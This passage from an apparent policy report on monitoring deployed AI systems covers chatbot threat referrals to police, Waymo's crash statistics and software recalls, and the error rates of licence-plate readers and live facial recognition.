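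Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected them. Incident reports can miss harms from chatbots because, if ChatGPT makes many people slightly lonelier, for example, none of them has a specific incident to report.

The study is a good guide to what practitioners consider missing, but it didn't measure how often monitoring fails or which gap causes the most harm. Its collection of papers also ended in June 2025, before OpenAI published its deployment simulations and Anthropic let outsiders study Claude's traffic.

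### Connecting use to harm

Even perfect monitoring of conversations would show only part of what an AI system does. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, wanted governments to join three kinds of information:

- **Integration and use:** which companies and industries use a model.
- **Application use:** what people do with the products built on it.
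- **Incidents and impacts:** the harm that follows, and wider effects on society.

Suppose applicants with foreign names complain that fifty employers have rejected them. A regulator couldn't tell why from the complaints alone, but application records might show that all fifty employers used AI to screen CVs, and integration records might show that their software ran on the same model. The regulator could then take the problem to one developer instead of investigating fifty employers.

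Different organisations hold these records, and they have reasons not to share them. Users expect privacy, business customers expect confidentiality, and a list of the industries that use a model would be valuable to competitors. Stein and colleagues proposed that governments start by requesting specific figures, such as use by industry, the purposes of requests and hours of downtime.

By late 2026, companies had published some of each kind of information, but not in a form that let anyone combine them. OpenAI's totals for users and business customers don't show whose products run on its models. Anthropic has released group descriptions and totals from the three outside studies, which leave out its business customers.

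Figures on incidents mostly count what the company did. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, about 700 a day, and 794 government requests for user data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 requests for the previous six months and 209 cases in which the company disclosed data. None of these figures shows how many children the reports helped to protect or how many suspects were innocent.

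*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027. Governments have published even less. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but no government appears to publish data linking the use of particular models to harm.

### Safety monitoring as surveillance

OpenAI can't look for people planning violence without also scanning other users' conversations. The strongest argument for this scanning is that the potential victims are not part of the conversation and can't protect themselves from a plan they don't know about.

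A case in Florida shows monitoring working as its supporters hope. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which cites the Palm Beach Post, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she refused to take him back. He also said that she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Detectives compared the logs with text messages he had sent her and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The police had evidence besides the chatbot conversations, though nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

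Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's account in June 2025 but did not call the police. In February 2026, according to police, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its software had detected the account and that reviewers had considered a referral but had not found "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the person had a second account, so the ban had not ended their access.

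OpenAI then promised to notify police of credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the revised rules would have sent the Tumbler Ridge shooter's case to the police. The old threshold may still have been reasonable. If reviewers saw 500 similar accounts that year and only one user attacked anyone, the new rules would send police to 499 people who would have hurt nobody. Many would accept that to save eight lives, but OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts its reviewers saw.

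One argument for confidentiality is that some people who have violent thoughts and want help will hide those thoughts if they expect a chatbot to report them. Neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can then respond. The published cases don't show how often this happens. False accusations can also be dangerous. Police stopped a Wisconsin driver at gunpoint after an outdated Flock alert.

Therapists face a similar conflict. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and answers to a licensing board, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's words and applies the company's own rules. Chatbot users also lack the legal protection that patients have, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

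A second arrest in Florida is harder to judge. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a woman who used Claude like a diary. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged threats against a sheriff's office, and people reviewed them before the police became involved. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the woman now faces a second-degree felony charge. If she expected no one to read her messages, they may have been closer to private thoughts than threats, but a reviewer can hardly tell that from the text.

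Monitoring could also spread to other subjects. Software that finds threats could find political dissent if someone changed its instructions. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom, and they mention an argument for monitoring use only by businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect private conversations, but it would have missed both the analyst and the Tumbler Ridge account.

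OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm. When it announced in August 2025 that it might report threats against others, many users were furious, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, and Huxiu described the same distinction a year later. Overriding a user's privacy is easier to justify when it protects someone else than when it protects the user. The number of users at risk also matters. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning, far more than any police service could visit. For these users, OpenAI relies on crisis resources, alerts to parents and the trusted contacts that adults can nominate.

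OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process, or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, before the company gives user data to a government. Its published standard for referring users to the police on its own initiative is an imminent and credible risk, but the company says it applies its criteria flexibly because people don't always state their target or timing. The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold, and counts two police referrals by the company within six weeks. Someone who tells Claude about violent thoughts therefore can't know in advance what would lead Anthropic's staff to call the police.

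## Measuring and correcting robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi crashes are easier to count than harmful conversations, because a crash leaves damage, recordings from the car's sensors and often a police report. On city streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, though studies disagree about how much less. Correcting the cars' faults has been harder. Twice within a year, Waymo updated its whole fleet to fix a fault, and its cars later made the same kind of mistake.

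### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
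| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The estimated 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, though other drivers probably ran into the Waymo in most of them.

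The human rate is harder to establish than Waymo's, because people don't report every crash. Waymo estimates it in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi's record shows the second kind of rate.
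3. Raise the injury figure, because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes.
4. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

Without the third step, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human one instead of 82%.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with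 people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

### What independent researchers found

For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

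The result depends partly on the researchers' judgement. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers considered too minor to report, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. Applying those shares to all 372 driverless Waymo crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, which would still make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human rate.

The choice of human benchmark can matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it relies on a model of how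 risk varies between neighbourhoods. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was below the human benchmark by both methods, 90% lower by its own and 76% lower by Teoh and colleagues'.

Empty cars also lower robotaxis' injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has no one inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' reportable crashes were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies with severe crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 66% of the human-driven crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Fewer people at risk is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cause crashes elsewhere.

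Jang's study also gives a reason to be careful with the crash descriptions, which the operators write. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model got only seven of these right. It seems to have followed the operators' wording, which could also mislead human readers, though perhaps less easily.

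Waymo's American competitors can't be compared in this way, because they publish little or nothing about how many miles they drive, and no federal rule requires them to. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

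### How many miles it takes to prove a death rate

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

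Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July 2026 and about 360 million by December. But the calculation requires that nobody has died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. This was weak evidence, because human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to count the crash because the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless.

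Each death raises the number of miles needed, as does a low human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is arguably too low for this purpose because it divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, although a fatal crash often involves several vehicles and would count against each. Teoh and colleagues' data give 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles for human drivers on city streets.

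| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

With one fatal crash, Waymo has met the standard in the right-hand column but not the one in the middle column. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would be harder still, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the 2016 rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at four million miles a week.

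Researchers therefore rely on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. The calculation also treats the fleet as a single, unchanging driver. But Waymo updates its software, and a mile driven in 2023 is evidence about today's cars only if no later release made them worse. One release in 2025 made them worse, at least around school buses.

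### From a crash report to a software update

In the United States, a fault in a robotaxi is supposed to go through five stages. The operator reports a crash, the federal regulator NHTSA investigates, the company files a recall, every car gets a remedy, and somebody checks that the remedy worked.

Companies file the reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required them to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds after it stops doing so. The order originally covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside when entering a car park. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one that applies to human drivers. An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA can demand the company's records. A recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and for a robotaxi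 the remedy may be a software update that doesn't require bringing the car in.

The order covers crashes only. A car that drives past a stopped school bus or between road workers without touching anyone may never appear in the federal data. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a bus with its stop arm out. News of that case led Austin's school district to check its own bus-camera recordings. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, so the district might never have known about these incidents without the cameras.

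### School buses

A Waymo car must stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Its software is also designed to avoid blocking buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they were blocking it and drove on. Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September.

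Waymo found the cause in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

A letter from Austin's school district, now in NHTSA's file, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that can't explain later cases. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, and Audacy reported another on 25 March.

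At least one of the January cases had a different cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes a car that stopped for the bus. When other drivers went past, the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had its signals on, and the agent wrongly answered no. The recall had corrected the software's mistake, but a mistake by remote staff could still lead a car to pass a stopped school bus.

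In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The period after the fix was also longer, so most incidents could fall within it even if the rate dropped. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 25 in the 40 weeks after, the weekly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

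Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of school bus passing violations that Austin's district recorded that school year, School Bus Fleet reports. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its updated cars handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The totals aren't enough to check this, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which Waymo doesn't appear to have published.

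### Freeways

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones began with a fault, followed by a halt, a recall, a return and a second halt. The dates come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Popa and Rivers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
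| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | The update reaches every car. Some freeway driving resumes on 25 June |
| Late July | Freeway rides return |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight incidents. On 5 November, three cars drive into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
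| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo from driverless driving on the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public. Waymo halts freeway rides in every market |
| By 21 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

The June recall report lists two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update was meant to improve recognition, change those priorities and slow a car down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help if a car entered one of these zones. The report describes these changes but contains no test results that would let an outsider judge them.

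A few months without an incident would not have shown much either. In the 27 weeks between the public launch and the May halt, the filing lists incidents on three days, or one every nine weeks. It mentions other events, so the true rate was probably higher. At one every nine weeks, there was more than a one-in-three chance that August and September would pass without an incident even if the update had done nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, Waymo would have needed 27 weeks without an incident, until about the end of January 2027. Counting each car involved as a separate incident would not shorten the wait, because a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next six.

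Waymo could have learned faster by sending cars with safety drivers through many different closures, or by simulating the closures. It may have done both. But the DMV concluded from the November incidents that the earlier corrective actions had not been enough.

By 30 November, the freeway recall had only a temporary remedy, keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The other November recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

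### Floods

The flood recall of May 2026 shows how quickly a company can act when it restricts its cars instead of trying to improve them. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded to this single incident the same day by changing the maps and weather rules for all 3,791 cars, so that they would avoid fast roads when and where flooding was likely.

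Those limits were only an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe the final one. But they were easier to check than the school-bus and freeway updates. It is easy to establish from a car's location records whether it stayed off a closed-off road, but harder to establish whether it will recognise the next unfamiliar arrangement of cones.

### When every car gets the same update

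Most recalls require the owner of an ordinary car to bring it to a dealer, and many owners never do. Waymo owns its cars and could update all of them to handle school buses in 12 days. Human drivers can't be corrected all at once in this way, because fining one person in Austin for passing a school bus doesn't change how everyone else there drives.

The 12-day process can also spread a fault. The school-bus problem arrived in a routine release, and Waymo finished removing it only after the affected software had been in wide use for about two months.

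Waymo limits this risk with staged rollouts. When a fix is urgent, though, cars still waiting for it keep making the mistake. In Austin, at 1.5 violations a week, a steady rollout over 12 days would have allowed only one or two violations that an instant rollout would have prevented. Staging is less effective at catching rare faults. If a tenth of the Austin cars had received the August release first, together they would have committed about one violation every seven weeks, and Waymo might well have released it to the rest before seeing any. To catch faults like this, a developer has to test the specific situation before release.

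Both faults are difficult to fix because in each case the software ranked two sensible rules wrongly. Keeping out of a bus's way is good behaviour, and so is avoiding hazards on a freeway. If Waymo gives more weight to staying still near a school bus, a car may stay still in front of an ambulance. An update that reverses the order of two rules can replace a known mistake with the opposite mistake in every car at once.

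Central control is still worthwhile despite these problems. A fault can spread through a fleet in weeks, but the operator can also remove it that quickly, and Waymo's injury rate has stayed far below the human one through several such episodes. The danger is greatest when a fault is rare enough to escape testing but serious enough that a few cases matter. Then it is often safer to stop the cars from attempting the affected behavior than to repair it quickly.

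### Why a safe fleet can deserve a restriction

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes comes from a comparison with human drivers on surface streets, so it is not an argument against California's freeway order. Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways, because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study period. Neither result is evidence that the cars can handle a freeway construction zone.

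Even an average that included freeways could hide a serious problem on them. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on every kind of road, while a robotaxi fleet has 0.01 on surface streets and 2 on freeways. If the fleet drives 98% of its miles on surface streets, its overall rate is about 0.05, which is 75% lower than the human rate even though its freeway rate is ten times higher. A regulator that barred the fleet from freeways would remove about four-fifths of its serious crashes and only 2% of its driving.

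These numbers are invented. Waymo's freeway incursions had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's defenders could argue that its cars may well be safer than human drivers on freeways overall, and that a passenger who can't take a Waymo may be driven by a tired human instead. Responding to the IIHS study in July 2026, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that officials should judge these cars by data over millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video".

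That advice is good for isolated incidents, but the freeway case was a repeated failure of one kind, and it came back after a recall that was supposed to end it. Waiting for crash statistics would have meant waiting for cars to hit road workers, who had not chosen to share a closed lane with a robotaxi and get nothing from the ride. The restriction also left out surface streets, where the evidence for Waymo is strong, so the DMV gave up only the benefits of freeway trips. Whether those trips were safer than human driving on average is still unknown, and Waymo could help by publishing a freeway comparison.

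### Who can order a robotaxi off the road

American authorities share the power over robotaxis, and those closest to the streets have the least of it.

| Authority | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | Requires crash reports, investigates defects, can order recalls | Doesn't license robotaxi services or choose their routes |
| National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (federal) | Investigates crashes and recommends changes | Can't order anyone to make them |
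| California DMV | Grants, restricts and suspends permits for driverless cars | Has no power in other states |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Licenses passenger services | Leaves road safety to the DMV |
| Cities and school districts | Report incidents, make requests, go to court | Usually can't set conditions for the service |

NHTSA's powers cover the whole country, but it works slowly. Thirteen months after opening its school-bus investigation, it was still asking whether the remedy had worked. The NTSB, which is investigating the Austin school-bus incidents, may take longer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB opened another case after a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

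The DMV acted within a week of the Burlingame incursion. Its order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. This puts the burden of proof on the company. Under a recall, Waymo could have announced that its remedy was complete and resumed freeway driving, and NHTSA would have had to open a new inquiry to challenge it.

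Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons of school days. Waymo declined, and the district had no permit it could restrict, so it kept asking and said it was exploring its legal options. Even in San Francisco, which has more robotaxis than almost anywhere, a supervisor had to ask the state to let residents vote on them, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). One reason to limit local power is that if every town set its own rules, a robotaxi might have to change its behaviour several times in one trip. Another is that a town could ban a service that was reducing injuries. But Austin's request covered only a few hours a day and concerned a fault that Waymo had admitted, and no local body could enforce it.

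Britain's system is more centralised. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government must authorise a vehicle before it can operate as self-driving, and an approved company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The government can later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, so one authority can do what NHTSA and the DMV do separately. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish reports, and withholding safety information can be a crime.

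The Act also sets a different standard, since its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo and IIHS compare robotaxis with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but the British standard is harder to meet. If careful drivers had half the average crash rate, IIHS's 68% reduction would shrink to 36%. Performance against the British standard is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

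Local authorities have a stronger role in one respect, because a robotaxi service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. None of this has had a test like Waymo's year on freeways, since the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

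## Overseeing police camera networks

Overseers of police cameras have to watch for both errors and misuse. The system sometimes leads police to the wrong car, and officers sometimes look up the right car for a bad reason, such as to follow a former girlfriend. This misuse is less obvious than a robotaxi driving into a closed lane, because the plate reader can be working exactly as its makers intended. More accurate cameras would reduce errors but make stalking easier.

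### From a photograph to a police stop

Suppose somebody steals a car in one Californian city and drives it past a Flock camera in another the next day.

1. **Photograph.** The camera takes a picture of the back of the car. San Diego has such cameras on streetlights at 500 locations, according to a report by the City of San Diego (2025).
2. **Reading.** Software turns the picture of the plate into letters and numbers and stores the record.
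3. **Comparison.** The system looks for the plate on hot lists, which are police lists of stolen cars and of vehicles with a link to a crime or a missing person.
4. **Alert.** If the plate is on a list, the police receive an alert.
5. **Check and stop.** The police should confirm the match before they stop the car.

The last step, responding to an alert, varies between departments. In Roseville, near Sacramento, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether it still wants the car. An officer then has to find the car, read its plate by eye and confirm the number with the dispatcher. In Los Angeles, an alert does not immediately show officers why a plate is on the list, according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). Officers often call for backup and a helicopter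 and order everyone out of the car. They used such tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests during a two-month review, so an earlier mistake can leave an innocent driver facing several officers with guns drawn.

### The city where 71% of alerts were wrong

In summer 2026, news sites reported that Flock's cameras in Roseville were wrong 71% of the time. According to Carscoops (2026), the figure comes from police records that Business Insider obtained. The Roseville Police Department also publishes the count, which covers 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles from 2023 and 2024. The camera had misread the plate in 1,011 of these alerts, and the other 416 were correct.

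The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* confuses the two by giving 29% in its headline as the share of plates read correctly. Even a very accurate camera can produce mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are so rare.

Suppose one car in 100,000 is on a hot list, and the cameras photograph ten million cars. The system flags 95 of the 100 listed cars. It misreads 1% of plates, and one misread plate in 400 happens to match a plate on the list, so it also flags one innocent car in 40,000, or 250 in total. By the alert-precision formula, 95 of the 345 alerts are correct, or about 28%. This is almost exactly Roseville's result, even though the system doesn't flag 99.9975% of innocent cars. Cutting misreads to 0.1% would raise the precision to 79%.

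Roseville does not appear to have published how many plates its cameras read. If it had 30 cameras, each making 5,500 scans a day (the average for Flock's network), they would have made about 120 million scans in two years. That would be one false alert for every 119,000 scans.

Flock says its system produces fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, according to Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026), while Roseville's rate is about 708,000 per million. Both could be accurate, because Flock's figure includes only the errors that somebody reports, and a dispatcher who sees that a plate doesn't match may just dismiss the alert. Roseville's cameras may also have been unusually bad. Carscoops mentions internal emails in which Flock's engineers worked on recurring accuracy problems there, and Jalopnik reports that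 the cameras failed to flag some wanted vehicles, misses that the 71% does not include.

Roseville says none of its misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its dispatchers had time to check each alert because there were only about two a day. Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. At two minutes each, checking them all would take twelve people working full shifts every day. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they could not respond to them.

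When police don't check a camera's reading of a license plate, or check it badly, a single wrong character can lead them to stop the wrong person. In Toledo, Ohio, a Flock camera read a "7" as a "2". Officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera confused the letter O with a zero, and police detained two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched. Officers who read the plate themselves should catch the first mistake but could easily miss the second.

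### Correct readings of outdated lists

Police can stop innocent people even when a camera reads the plate correctly if the hot list is wrong, as it was in the Wisconsin stop. The Los Angeles review provides rare data on how often this happens. In August and September 2025, the department's cameras read plates 210.6 million times. The inspector general could trace the outcomes of alerts only from cameras inside patrol cars, made by Axon. Those cameras flagged 5,911 different plates, and officers recovered 337 stolen cars and made 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, about one for every two stolen cars recovered, the camera read the plate correctly but the hot list wrongly showed the car as stolen.

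404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats the 161 cases as 161 traffic stops. The review doesn't establish that, because officers may have ruled out theft for some of the cars without stopping them. The review's records are also poor. They list "no action" for 4,575 of the plates, but the software enters that whenever an officer selects nothing.

The department blamed other police forces and car owners who were slow to report that a stolen car had been recovered. Entries on California's state list remain until the agency that made them removes them, while the department's own manual entries expire after three days. An expiry date on every entry would help many owners who have their cars back, but police would stop looking for cars that are still missing unless somebody renewed the entry.

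A network also spreads one department's mistakes to police far away. According to 404 Media, police in Minnesota tracked Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, for days and then stopped him, because a California department had listed the plate of the car he was reviewing as stolen.

### London's face-scanning cameras

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that time, more than three million people walked past the cameras and officers made 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that there were ten false alerts.

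The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003% of all faces scanned. At most about 1% of its alerts were false, because the 962 arrests presumably followed at least 962 correct alerts. In Roseville, 71% of alerts were false, but false alerts were only 0.0008% of scans if the cameras made 120 million scans. Police can accurately quote false alerts as a share of scans, and critics can accurately quote them as a share of alerts.

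London's alerts are more reliable mainly because the people police are looking for are more common among those scanned. Roughly one passer-by in 3,000 led to an arrest in London, while perhaps one car in 290,000 led to a correct alert in Roseville. The Met chooses both the watchlist and where to put its cameras, while Flock's cameras photograph all traffic, day and night.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met calls this a very small sample and says the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of passers-by were black. If half were, eight or more of ten independent false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18. If a fifth were, it would happen about one time in 13,000. The burden on the people wrongly flagged would be the same whatever caused the imbalance, but even a significant difference would not prove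 that the software is worse at recognising black faces. If black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, a black passer-by has more potential lookalikes there.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. A correct alert can identify someone the police only want to check on, such as a person under court-imposed conditions. The false alert rate does not help decide who should be on the watchlist.

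The value of live facial recognition depends heavily on where police use it. In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on street fixtures for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. The system produced one false match and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

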